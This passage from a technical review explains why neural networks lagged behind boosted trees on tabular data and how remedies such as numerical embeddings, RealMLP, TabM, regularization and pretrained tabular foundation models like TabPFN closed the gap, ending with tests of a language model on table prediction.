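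The researchers tested the encodings on 11 datasets, chosen mostly because trees did well on them. They compared ensembles of each model, including CatBoost. The table shows average ranks across all 11 datasets, from a ranking that also included other models.

| Ensemble | Gesture dataset, accuracy | California housing, error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 66.5% | 0.486 | 8.5 |
| MLP, piecewise-linear with tree bins | 67.3% | 0.435 | 5.1 |
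| MLP, periodic | 70.0% | 0.453 | 3.0 |
| CatBoost | 69.2% | 0.430 | 3.6 |

The ranks vary so much between datasets that 3.0 and 3.6 are effectively tied. Periodic encodings did not help XGBoost on the three datasets where the researchers tried them, so the encodings seem to fix a weakness of networks rather than add useful information.

It is harder to say which weakness is involved, because both encodings break rotation invariance and make rapid variation along a column easier to fit. A few comparisons within the study help separate the two explanations.

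A purely linear embedding multiplies each feature by its own list of trainable numbers. The first layer of the MLP is also linear, so adding the embedding doesn't let the network express anything the plain MLP can't. Even so, it lowered the error of a single MLP on California housing from 0.495 to 0.475 and improved scores on nine of the 11 datasets, though some of the differences are tiny. The benefit must therefore come from training. With the embedding, the effective weight on each column is built from products of trainable numbers, much as in the spindly network, so this result fits the rotation invariance explanation better than the one based on jumps.

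Results for the FT-Transformer suggest the opposite. The model is already not rotation-invariant, yet replacing its linear embedding with a piecewise-linear encoding and a small nonlinear layer lowered the California error from 0.465 to 0.442 and raised accuracy on the Adult income dataset from 85.8% to 87.0%. A plausible reason is that the change makes rapid variation easier to fit.

However, jumps alone don't seem to be what matters. The researchers also tried a version that sets a component to 1 as soon as the value enters the bin, which puts a jump at every edge. With tree-based bins, it did worse than the piecewise-linear version on six of eight datasets. These gaps were mostly small, and this version discards the position within each bin, so the result is only weak evidence against the jump explanation.

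A cleaner test would apply the waves to mixtures of columns, which would keep the rapid variation but lose the original axes. Gorishniy and colleagues report that embedding each feature separately was crucial, which suggests that the axes matter. Dragoi and colleagues included a mixing version among their Fourier features, but their main comparison pools it with other encodings. Their convolutional network also improved with the new inputs even though it is not rotation-invariant, so the benefit probably does not come only from breaking rotation invariance.

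*From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) studies spline-based encodings of numerical inputs. It cites surveys that found that most research still focuses on the main body of the network and that numerical inputs often get only standard scaling.

### RealMLP, one component at a time

In *Better by Default* (2024), Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart developed RealMLP by trying many small changes to an MLP with three hidden layers of 256 units. They used 118 datasets to choose the changes and default settings, then tested the result on 90 others.

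The preprocessing subtracts a feature's median and divides by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. It then applies

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²)

which keeps every value between −3 and 3. A value of 1 becomes 0.95, while an extreme value of 30 becomes 2.99, so outliers lose most of their influence. Each numerical feature then gets an embedding of four numbers: the value itself and three weighted sums of cosine waves.

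A scaling layer then multiplies each input by its own trainable factor. These factors have a higher learning rate than the other weights, so the network can quickly amplify useful columns and shrink useless ones. The activation functions are also trainable, so each unit can vary between a straight line and a curve.

The remaining changes are to the training procedure. The learning rate rises and falls four times. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights, both fade out in the second half of training. In two-class problems, label smoothing replaces targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. The Adam optimizer averages the size of recent gradients over roughly 20 steps instead of the usual 1,000.

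The researchers then undid one change at a time and retuned the learning rate. The table gives the resulting increase in error on the 118 development datasets.

| Change undone | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical embeddings | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| Shorter averaging in Adam | 2.0% | 22.8% |
| Varying learning rate | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| Label smoothing | 1.8% | not used |
| Scaling layer | 1.4% | 1.0% |
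| Initialization based on the data | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Dropout | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Weight decay | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Trainable activation functions | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Switching a simplified version of RealMLP back to the bell-curve rescaling used in earlier studies raised its error by 2.3% in classification and 6.3% in regression.

The large regression figures exaggerate how much embeddings and the change to Adam matter. RealMLP uses strong weight decay, and Holzmüller and colleagues found that removing the embeddings or the Adam change hurt performance much less when the decay was weaker. The settings had also been tuned to one another on these same datasets, so undoing any one of them leaves the others slightly mistuned.

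The complete RealMLP had 15% lower error than a standard MLP on the unseen datasets, in both classification and regression. In classification, no single component matters much, and the gain is the sum of small improvements. Giving the standard MLP only RealMLP's preprocessing and architecture reduced the error by 3% in classification and 10% in regression. Much of the improvement therefore came from how training selects a function rather than from which functions the network can express, so it is hard to attribute RealMLP's success to any one inductive bias that the standard MLP lacks.

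With default settings, RealMLP had a lower average error than boosted trees on the 90 test datasets, but on the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues it did worse than CatBoost in classification and about as well in regression. On that benchmark's electricity dataset, where MLPs had missed the irregular pattern along the date column, a network that looks up similar training rows did especially well. So irregular targets may still be a problem for MLPs on some tables, even with periodic inputs.

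### TabM and the value of ensembling

Some of the trees' advantage over a single MLP might come from combining many models rather than from thresholds or splits. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) is a good test of this, because it gives an MLP the benefits of an ensemble without making it more like a tree.

TabM contains 32 MLPs that share most of their weights. In each layer, member i computes

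s_i ⊙ (W(r_i ⊙ x)) + b_i

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All members share the large weight matrix W, and each has its own short lists r_i, s_i and b_i. If x = (3, 1) and r_i = (1, −1), the member multiplies W by (3, −1). In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights, and another member adds only 1,536. TabM's prediction is the average over all members.

The researchers built the model up in steps on 46 datasets. Averaging the predictions of 32 independently trained MLPs already outperformed the FT-Transformer. They then trained the same 32 networks side by side, stopping when the average prediction was best instead of stopping each network at its own best point. This improved the predictions again, although the architecture was the same. Sharing W across the networks helped further, even though it removed most of the parameters, and they conclude that sharing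 acts as regularization, which limits overfitting.

The members of each TabM are poor models on their own. They look overfitted, and even the best one is no better than an ordinary MLP. Their average generalizes much better, so their errors must differ enough to cancel. Sharing weights also reduced the proportion of units that never activate from 29% to 14%.

TabM also performs well on very large tables. On a weather dataset with 13 million rows, the error was 1.484 for a plain MLP, 1.423 for XGBoost and 1.409 for a version of TabM with feature embeddings. However, TabM took 1.3 hours to train, while XGBoost took ten minutes.

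These results suggest that part of the trees' earlier lead came from comparing ensembles of trees with single networks. But ordinary averaging explains only some of that lead. In the embedding experiments of Gorishniy and colleagues, averaging several plain MLPs closed 55% of the gap to CatBoost on the gesture dataset but only 14% on California housing. Because TabM averages its members' predictions, it resembles a random forest more than boosting.

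The list r_i in TabM's first layer, which multiplies the inputs before the network mixes them, was critical. Removing it made the predictions worse, while keeping it and dropping all the later lists made them slightly better. Gorishniy and colleagues attribute this to diversity among the members, since each starts from a different version of the inputs. But when TabM has no embeddings, the list also gives every column its own trainable factor, like RealMLP's scaling layer. This breaks rotation invariance, which may also help. Running TabM on rotated tables would show how much each effect contributes.

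### Regularization and the cost of finding it

If weight sharing helps because it restrains overfitting, other ways of restraining overfitting should help too. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) tested this without changing the basic network, an MLP with nine layers of 512 units. For each dataset, they searched among 13 regularization methods for the best combination. The methods included weight decay, dropout, skip connections and training on blends of rows.

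The regularized MLPs beat XGBoost on 26 of 40 classification datasets, lost on 12 and tied on two. By the study's scores, the MLP without regularization beat XGBoost on only 15 and lost on 25. The best combinations of regularization methods differed between datasets but often included methods from every family.

The metric, balanced accuracy, may have favoured the networks somewhat. It counts rare classes as heavily as common ones, and the networks trained on a similarly weighted loss. On a bank marketing dataset, even the unregularized MLP scored 78% against 73% for XGBoost. But class weighting can't explain the improvement from regularization, because the MLPs used it both with and without regularization.

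The usual objection is that each search could take up to four days on 20 processor cores for a single dataset. XGBoost had the same time limit, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but few users would spend so long on one table. After 15 minutes of searching, the MLPs won on 21 datasets and lost on 17, which is not a significant difference. After 30 minutes they won on 25 and lost on 13, which is a significant difference, so the advantage requires some tuning but not four days.

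Holzmüller and colleagues avoided most of the search by training RealMLP and three boosted-tree programs, each with carefully chosen defaults, and keeping whichever did best on validation rows. This was faster on average than 50 steps of random search for a single method and about as accurate as the best of those searches. If settings chosen on one collection of tables work this well on another, much of the bias a network needs must be common to many tables.

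### Do the remedies work by resisting noise?

Regularization should help most when the targets are noisy. Tables often leave out important causes, so two houses with identical rows can sell for different prices. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, propose that this noise explains much of the success of embeddings, TabM and networks that look up similar rows.

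They write the target as

y = f(x) + e^{g(x)} · ε

where ε is standard normal noise, and they train CatBoost to estimate both f and g. This gives an estimated noise level for every test row. When they sorted the rows by it, XGBoost's advantage over a plain MLP was largest among the noisiest rows, and so was the advantage of periodic embeddings. Squared errors are larger on noisy rows anyway, which would widen any difference, but the differences grew faster than the MLP's own error.

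Stronger evidence comes from an artificial dataset with 20 independent, normally distributed features, where both f and g are randomly initialized MLPs. The target has no built-in jumps, and no column matters much more than a typical mixture of columns, so neither an irregular target nor the table's natural axes should favour one method. Periodic embeddings and TabM still beat the plain MLP where the noise was high.

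The researchers also made an image dataset noisier by keeping 50 randomly chosen values from each picture and discarding the other 3,022. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | All 3,072 values | 50 values |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.3% | 47.5% |
| MLP with embeddings | 57.2% | 48.7% |
| Ensemble of separate MLPs | 60.9% | 49.4% |
| TabM | 61.0% | 50.5% |

Embeddings hurt performance on the full images but helped on the reduced ones, and TabM beat an ordinary ensemble only on the reduced ones. Hiding inputs makes the class less certain, as the hypothesis requires, but it also leaves fewer columns and removes most neighbouring pixels, and either change could affect the ranking.

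The noise explanation partly overlaps with the rotation-invariance explanation. With many rows, the bound of Warmuth and colleagues for rotation-invariant learners is roughly proportional to the noise variance, so a method that breaks rotation invariance should gain most on noisy targets. The artificial dataset suggests that some of the benefit has another source.

### Copying the tree

The most direct remedy is to give the network the form of a tree. Popov, Morozov and Babenko (2019), in *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, did this with NODE, a network made of soft trees that gradient descent can train. Each tree is oblivious, meaning that all nodes at the same depth ask the same question. An ordinary split is all or nothing and has no useful derivative, so NODE replaces it with a gradual one:

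c(x) = σ((Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ − b) / τ)

The weights wⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, and training can push most of them to exactly zero. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, b is the threshold, and τ determines how sharp the split is. If a row gets c = 0.9 at the first level and 0.2 at the second, it belongs to the four leaves with weights of 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08. The tree's prediction is the sum of each leaf's value times its weight.

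With tuning, NODE had the lowest error on four of six datasets.

| Dataset and measure | XGBoost | Plain network | NODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, error rate | 11.12% | 10.41% | 10.34% |
| Higgs, error rate | 23.28% | 21.40% | 21.01% |
| Click, error rate | 33.34% | 33.25% | 33.12% |
| YearPrediction, squared error | 78.53 | 79.99 | 76.21 |
| Microsoft, squared error | 0.5544 | 0.5608 | 0.5570 |
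| Yahoo, squared error | 0.5420 | 0.5773 | 0.5692 |

The plain network had already beaten XGBoost on Epsilon, Higgs and Click, so a lack of tree structure was not holding it back there. The other three datasets, where XGBoost led, are a better test of whether adding that structure helps. NODE overtook XGBoost on YearPrediction, but it closed only 59% of the gap on Microsoft and 23% on Yahoo. Popov and colleagues suspect that oblivious trees are a poor fit for Yahoo, because CatBoost, which also uses them, trailed XGBoost there.

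Later comparisons were less favourable to NODE. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) points out that NODE is already much like an ensemble. Once the other networks were ensembled too, a simple residual network nearly matched NODE, and the FT-Transformer outperformed it. Kadra and colleagues found that their regularized MLPs beat NODE on 19 of the 21 datasets where it ran, although NODE had to use default settings.

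One likely reason is that NODE has the structure of a tree but doesn't learn the way a tree does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that NODE's splits are smooth and use weighted combinations of features. An ordinary tree searches for one column to use at each split, whereas NODE starts with weight on every column and has to discard the useless ones by gradient descent, as a plain MLP does.

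Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*, instead left the column selection to trees and used the result to initialize an MLP. Any tree can be written as a network in which each first-layer unit checks one split and each second-layer unit identifies one leaf. They trained a forest or boosted trees, converted them into these two layers with slightly softened splits, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained the whole network as usual.

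Networks initialized from a random forest did better than randomly initialized ones on nine of ten datasets and tied on the other. On California housing, initializing from boosted trees lowered the squared error from 0.258 to 0.206, about the same as the 0.208 of the boosted trees themselves. The tree-initialized networks matched boosted trees on roughly half of the datasets.

The networks kept the sparsity they got from the trees. Most weights in the first two layers started at zero and stayed close to it. The networks did not simply keep the trees' predictions, since before training they predicted no better than randomly initialized networks, and the more accurate tree model did not always produce the more accurate network. The lasting sparsity fits the view that plain MLPs have trouble finding the relevant columns and combinations. But the copied layers also contain sharp thresholds, so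 the experiment supports the jump explanation as well. The network is also not trained entirely from scratch, because its initial weights come from trees already fitted to the table.

### Which explanations gain support?

The best-supported conclusion is that a network can match boosted trees without using step functions or greedy splits. RealMLP and TabM have neither, and NODE, which imitates a tree's form most closely, fell behind simpler networks.

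Among the proposed biases, treating each column separately has the broadest support. It appears in numerical embeddings, RealMLP's scaling layer, TabM's first layer and the tree-initialized networks, and linear embeddings help even though they don't expand the set of functions the network can represent. The evidence that fitting irregular targets matters is narrower, resting mainly on the transformer, which gained from nonlinear encodings after its symmetry was broken, and on individual datasets such as electricity.

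Overfitting to noise deserves more weight than it got in the 2022 debate. In one large study, networks that had lost to XGBoost beat it when regularization was the only change, and embeddings and TabM helped on artificial data with no natural axes or built-in jumps. But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause, because averaging and regularization reduce error from many sources. An experiment that varied noise, jumps and rotation independently, with and without each remedy, could separate these causes, but none of these studies included one.

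## How did pretrained networks overtake trees?

Pretrained networks overtook trees by training on millions of other tables first. Boosting learns each table from scratch, using assumptions that programmers built into the algorithm. A tabular foundation model learns a method of prediction in pretraining, mostly on artificial tables, so its developers can change its inductive bias by changing those tables. Researchers agree that pretraining works but disagree about why.

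### Training on artificial tables

Most of these models are prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. Pretraining repeats the same steps over and over:

1. Draw a random data-generating process from the synthetic prior.
2. Generate a table with it and choose one column as the target.
3. Hide the target in some of the rows.
4. Let a transformer predict the hidden values from the rest of the table.
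5. Adjust the transformer's weights by gradient descent to improve such predictions, then start again with a new process.

The process is usually a structural causal model, a graph in which each variable is a random function of earlier variables, often with added noise. Suppose it draws a number A at random, sets B to A², and sets C to the larger of A and B. The table might show B and C as features and ask whether A is positive. Whenever C is larger than B, A is positive, because only a positive number can exceed its own square. The network isn't given the formulas, so it has to find this pattern in the labelled rows. The next table follows a different rule, so memorizing the old one doesn't help, and the network can improve only by getting better at finding rules.

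*Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the artificial tables used to train Amazon's model. Each classification table has 160 to 5,120 labelled rows, 1,280 rows with hidden targets, up to 50 features and up to ten classes. The network processed 2,048 tables per training step and about 28.7 million in total.

The training loss is the average, over tables from the synthetic prior, of

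−Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | xⱼ, D)

Here D is the set of labelled rows, xⱼ and yⱼ are the features and hidden target of another row, and θ stands for the network's weights. A probability of 0.8 for the correct class adds 0.22 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

### Why this loss leads to a Bayesian prediction

A very small synthetic prior might generate tables with two yes-or-no features each. The target follows feature 1 in half of the tables and feature 2 in the other half, and noise flips 10% of the targets. The network receives two labelled rows and one query.

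| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | yes | yes | yes |
| Labelled | yes | no | yes |
| Query | no | yes | ? |

If the target follows feature 1, these two labels have a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. If it follows feature 2, noise must have flipped the second label, so the probability is 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. Therefore, nine in ten tables that look like this follow feature 1. The hidden target is "yes" with probability 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18.

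A network that predicts 0.18 on such tables has an average loss of 0.471. Predicting 0.10, as if feature 1 were certain to be the right one, gives 0.501, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.693. The loss is lowest at 0.18, so training pushes the network towards the prediction Bayes' rule would give, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

The same argument works for any prior. Among all the tables the prior can generate with labelled rows D and query x, let p(y | x, D) be the share whose hidden target is y. If the network predicts the distribution q, its average loss is

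−Σ_y p(y | x, D) · log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy of p, does not depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest at q = p. Writing φ for a data-generating process, the rules of probability give

p(y | x, D) = Σ_φ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D), where p(φ | D) is proportional to p(D | φ) · p(φ)

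This is the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all processes and gives more weight to those that are common in the prior and fit the labelled rows well. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) state it as the target for Google's model. A real network only approximates it, because its size and training are limited. The argument also doesn't cover tables that the prior cannot generate.

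A Bayesian prediction can adapt its assumptions to the table. Suppose a prior generates step functions and smooth curves equally often, and the labelled rows of a new table are three times as probable under the step functions. The prediction then gives step functions a weight of 75%. On another table, smooth curves might get most of the weight. Boosted trees are limited to step functions on both tables, and a plain MLP is limited to continuous functions.

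### From a new table to a prediction

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, in which each item collects information from other items and gives more weight to those with higher relevance scores. TabPFN-3, from Prior Labs, applies attention in several stages. Suppose a lender has four past applicants with known outcomes and one new applicant. The network first compares the values within each column, so it can represent whether an income is high relative to others in the table. It then condenses each applicant's columns into one list of numbers. Next, the past applicants' lists exchange information with one another, and the new applicant's list collects information from them.

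The network receives the known outcomes at the beginning, so what it extracts from a column can depend on how that column relates to repayment. It can therefore discount an uninformative feature without being fitted to the new table.

In the last step of classification, the network scores the new applicant's list against each past applicant's. It converts each score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, and the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with invented scores.

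| Past applicant | Repaid | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | no | −1 | 0.03 |

The predicted probability of repayment is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. The real model averages several such votes and repeats the procedure on differently ordered and rescaled versions of the table.

Regression needs a different last step. Mitra-v2, for example, divides the target's range into 1,000 bins, predicts a probability for each, and returns the mean of that distribution.

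### From a thousand rows to a million

The first TabPFN, from 2022, could handle only about a thousand rows of clean numerical data. TabPFN v2, published in *Nature* in 2025, could also handle categorical features, missing values and outliers. The table shows how the main models differ in their attention, context size and prior.

| Model | Attention | Rows in context | Synthetic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
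| TabPFN (2022) | between whole rows | up to 1,000 | causal graphs |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | between cells, alternating along rows and columns | up to 10,000 | causal graphs |
| TabICLv2 (2026) | between cells at first, then between whole rows | up to 60,000 in pretraining | causal graphs from a revised generator |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | between cells at first, then between whole rows | up to 1,000,000 | causal graphs with more kinds of functions, including spatial and temporal ones |
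| TabFM (2026) | between cells at first, then between whole rows | up to 16,384 in pretraining | causal graphs |
| Mitra-v2 (2026) | between cells, alternating along rows and columns | up to 5,120 in pretraining, 32,768 in use | 70% causal graphs, 30% trees |

Attention between cells improved predictions, according to Prior Labs, but it takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 rows and 20 columns, comparing every pair of rows separately in each column takes 20 · 10,000² = 2 billion comparisons per layer, while comparing whole rows takes 100 million. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 therefore summarize each column using little computation, condense the rows, and then compare every row with every other.

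No single architecture explains the success of these models, since Mitra-v2 does well without condensing rows. Size does not explain it either. The classification version of TabPFN v2 has 7 million weights, while its weaker predecessor has 26 million. Mitra-v2 has about 77 million and performs about as well as TabFM, which has 400 million according to its developers and 1.6 billion according to Tao and colleagues.

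Mitra-v2 has the same classification architecture as the original Mitra, but its rating on TabArena's classification datasets is 1,756, compared with 1,350 for the original. Part of the difference is because the older model could not run on 32% of those datasets and received substitute scores there. The rest must come from training and from how the developers apply the model. They enlarged the practice tables and changed the prior and the optimizer, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment separates the effects of these changes. Unlike TabPFN-3, Mitra-v2 also briefly fine-tunes eight copies of the network on each new table, so not all of its performance comes from pretraining.

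### Did the trees' bias enter through the training data?

Developers put tree-generated functions into some priors, but these functions do not seem to be the main reason for the networks' success. A generator can fit a tree model while making a table and use it as one of the functions that produce the data. Training on such tables exposes the networks to thresholds and to rules that depend on single columns.

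| Model | Share of practice tables from tree-based generators |
|---|---|
| TabICL, first version | 30%, using XGBoost inside causal graphs |
| TabForestPFN and Attic | 50%, using decision trees |
| Mitra | 50%, using several kinds of trees |
| Mitra-v2 | 30%, using five kinds of trees |

In Mitra-v2, another 35% of the tables come from causal graphs that mix several kinds of functions, and trees are among them.

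Den Breejen and colleagues built TabForestPFN in 2024 with equal shares of causal and tree-generated data. *Mitra* (2025) points out that neither they nor the developers of TabICL and Attic studied how the proportions affect the result. It reports a test of this for its own prior and an experiment that adds the generators one at a time.

The causal prior was the best single prior in that study. A mixture of tree generators alone lacked variety, because a model trained on data from one kind of tree predicted well on data from the others. According to Tao and colleagues, the study also showed that combining causal and tree-based generators worked better than any single prior. Trees therefore seem to improve a prior that would work reasonably well without them.

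The exact share of tables generated by trees matters little, since Tao and colleagues varied the weights of the generators in Mitra-v2 and saw almost no change in accuracy. Removing trees altogether is a stronger test of their importance, because even a small share of 28.7 million tables gives the model many examples to learn from. The researchers also pretrained the model further on tables whose features had the stronger correlations typical of real data. Regression results got worse, so making artificial tables resemble real ones in one respect evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions.

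In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about how much the prior matters. They kept the architecture, optimizer and computing budget fixed and changed only the practice tables. Their prior combines trees, random networks, smooth random functions and other mechanisms in one graph, then adds features of real data such as heavy tails, missing values and misleading correlations. They report consistent improvements, especially on irregular datasets, and find that the variety of mechanisms and the added realism each contribute. The two results are compatible if adding a missing kind of data helps a lot but changing the proportions of an already varied mixture does not.

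Another way to look for the trees' bias in pretrained networks is to test whether they, like trees, are unaffected by any rescaling that keeps a column's values in order. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. Two smooth distortions lowered the accuracy of TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and Mitra by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, about half the loss for an MLP trained on the distorted data. But replacing every value with its rank in the column lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for TabPFN v2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2. Mitra lost only 0.4 points, because its preprocessing already converts values to quantiles. TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 had thus learned to handle mild rescaling, but unlike trees, they were still affected by some changes that kept the values in order.

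Pretrained networks also differ in how well they ignore useless columns. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built a task with three informative features and added hundreds of columns of independent noise. TabICLv2 lost much more accuracy than TabPFN-2.6. When the researchers made the noise columns near-copies of one another, most of the difference disappeared. Pretraining therefore doesn't automatically produce a tree's preference for a few useful columns, and the strength of that preference varies between models.

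### Bayesian inference or learned retrieval?

On the Bayesian account, a pretrained network should do well when its prior contains processes like the one behind the new table. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how well four priors cover real datasets. They generated 1,024 artificial tables from each prior and described every table, real or artificial, by 21 numbers, such as the share of categorical columns and the strength of the link between single features and the target. They counted a real dataset as covered if it was closer to some artificial table than that table was to its fifth-nearest artificial neighbour.

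TabICLv2's prior had the widest coverage, at 58% of TabArena's classification datasets. Models with better coverage also tended to predict better, but this was largely due to TabICLv2, which ranked first in both. The link mostly disappeared once the researchers subtracted each model's average coverage, so a model did not predict noticeably better on the datasets its prior covered best.

TabSwift's performance is even harder to explain by coverage alone. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed its prior from the published description and found that it covered none of TabArena's classification datasets. Yet in the comparison by Tao and colleagues, TabSwift has a rating of 1,338 on those datasets, only 21 points below tuned and ensembled XGBoost. Coverage in this sense therefore cannot be necessary for good predictions. A Bayesian could reply that the 21 numbers used to measure coverage omit what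 matters, such as the shape of the boundary between classes.

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case against the Bayesian account in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*. They pretrained 88 networks, each on a single real table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. A network pretrained only on a table of handwritten digits, with one column per pixel, predicted California house prices well. Another, pretrained only on a table about colleges, performed nearly as well as a random forest across the benchmark datasets.

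A table that was useful for one test dataset tended to be useful for the others, and tables from the same subject area as the test dataset had no advantage. The number of features was by far the best predictor of a table's usefulness, while the number of rows hardly mattered. When the researchers removed about 70% of the columns from the college table, the network did no better than a linear model, but when they removed 70% of the rows, its performance stayed close to that of a random forest.

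Columns matter because they determine how many prediction tasks a table offers. During pretraining, any column can serve as the target and any subset of the others as features. A table with k columns therefore offers up to k · 2^(k−1) tasks, which is 5,120 for 10 columns and about 10 million for 20. To separate the number of tasks from the number of columns, Shaheen and colleagues left the tables unchanged and limited the tasks used in training. The networks did barely better than chance when trained on five tasks, but did well when trained on tens of thousands. This is the most convincing experiment in the study because it varies only the number of tasks.

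The quality of the pretraining tasks also matters. In pretraining on 1,732 real tables, discarding every table with fewer than 30 features worsened the results because it removed many distinct tasks. Removing mostly empty or redundant columns improved the results.

Shaheen and colleagues argue that a Bayesian explanation requires the new task to lie within the range of the pretraining tasks, which is implausible when those tasks all come from pictures of digits. They propose that the networks learn retrieval instead, finding labelled rows relevant to the query and combining their targets much as a nearest-neighbour method does, but with a learned measure of similarity. Frank Hutter, one of Shaheen's co-authors, also helped develop the original Bayesian account.

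Three findings support their proposal. First, they gave the 88 networks queries that were exact copies of labelled rows. The networks best at recovering the known label also tended to predict best on new rows, with a correlation of 0.89. However, a better network is likely to do better at both tasks, whatever method it uses.

The second finding comes from a change to the attention layers. Attention normally transforms the query row and the labelled row with different weights before comparing them. The researchers forced both to use the same weights. If q and k are the transformed rows and both have length 1, the score becomes

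q · k = 1 − ½ · ‖q − k‖²

so it depends only on the distance between them. On three pretraining tables that had given poor results, this raised the ROC AUC by 0.109 on average. On three good tables it made almost no difference (−0.003), and with the full collection of real tables the change was 0.0001. Comparing rows by distance thus appears to be enough for networks of this kind. The third finding is that networks with good results had more similar attention patterns than networks with poor ones, even though each had trained on a different table.

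A network could, however, carry out approximate Bayesian inference by retrieving rows. In Gaussian process regression, a standard Bayesian method, the prediction is a weighted sum of the known targets, with weights that depend on the similarity between rows. The proof about the training loss also still holds, since it describes the best prediction on tables drawn from the prior. But the single-table results show that this proof cannot explain success on tables far outside the prior.

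Shaheen and colleagues also cite Klötergens and colleagues, who found that current models make predictions that are inconsistent with a single joint distribution. For example, a model that predicts income from age and then postcode from both can imply a different joint probability than if it predicts postcode from age and then income from both. The models therefore can't be doing exact Bayesian inference under a single joint distribution, though they could still be approximating it.

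The evidence for the retrieval account is limited because the experiments used only real pretraining tables and only networks that compare whole rows. Shaheen and colleagues concede that networks with broader training might perform approximate Bayesian inference. Also, a network that comes close to a random forest has not overtaken tuned boosted trees. Retrieval may explain why pretraining transfers at all, but the variety of the practice tables more likely explains why the best models went further.

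### What happens inside the networks

Biloš and colleagues used 49 classification datasets to study how each trained network makes its predictions. They found that a vote among labelled rows approximates TabPFN v2's predictions well. Averaging the known labels, weighted by attention from a late layer, gave an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 85.4% for the full model. With equal weights, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the most common class. Mitra uses a similar vote.

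TabICLv2 works differently. A rule that averages its final lists of numbers for each class, then assigns a query to the class with the nearest average, reaches 85.4%, against the model's 86.4%. The same rule loses 33 points on TabPFN v2's lists, and the voting rule loses 40 on TabICLv2's. Both methods rely on similarity to labelled rows, which fits the retrieval account, but pretraining evidently does not lead every network to the same algorithm. For regression, no simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's predictions.

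The study also examined which symmetries the networks have. Reordering the rows or columns of a table, or renaming its classes, should not change the predictions. All three networks ignore row order by design, except that TabPFN v2 has a row marker, which can be removed. Mitra also treats all columns alike. TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 mark each column's position, so they had to learn to ignore column order.

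The pretrained networks learned only approximately that column order doesn't matter. Reordering the columns changed accuracy by up to 8 points on some datasets, which is one reason these models average predictions over several column orders. Yet when Biloš and colleagues removed the position information, average accuracy hardly changed. Without that information, TabPFN v2 gave identical predictions after any swap within its pairs of columns or any reordering of the pairs. TabICLv2 gave identical predictions when all columns shifted by the same number of places.

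None of the three networks is designed to ignore class names. Predicting each class separately against all the others makes the order of the classes irrelevant without lowering accuracy, but it requires one run per class.

A network that treats columns too symmetrically can lose information. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, all eight possible rows are equally likely, and the target copies the first column. A network that only adds up the columns cannot distinguish (yes, no, no) from (no, yes, no), because both contain one "yes". It can get at most six of the eight rows right, or 75%. A network needs a way to treat columns differently once it has seen how they relate to the target. Biloš and colleagues suggest that Mitra does this because the known labels interact with the columns from the first layer.

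The first version of TabICL lacked this early information about labels, and deleting its position markers lowered its score by about 15 points. When the researchers retrained it from scratch to ignore both column order and class names, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.3%. Building in a correct symmetry therefore does not always work better than learning it, because the effect depends on the rest of the architecture.

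### Why language models fail at the same task

General language models are also transformers that can learn from examples in their input, but they predict poorly from tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a whole training table and the test rows in one prompt, without tools.

They first checked whether the model had memorized any of the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the training table, then had the model classify those rows. A learner that relied only on the prompt could not name the missing class, but the model identified it almost perfectly on two well-known datasets. After excluding such cases and other unsuitable data, they kept 11 datasets.

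Tests ruled out four common explanations for the model's poor predictions. Moving the classes further apart helped the model only a little, while the conventional methods succeeded. The model could read columns in text form, since it found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at once made a difference.

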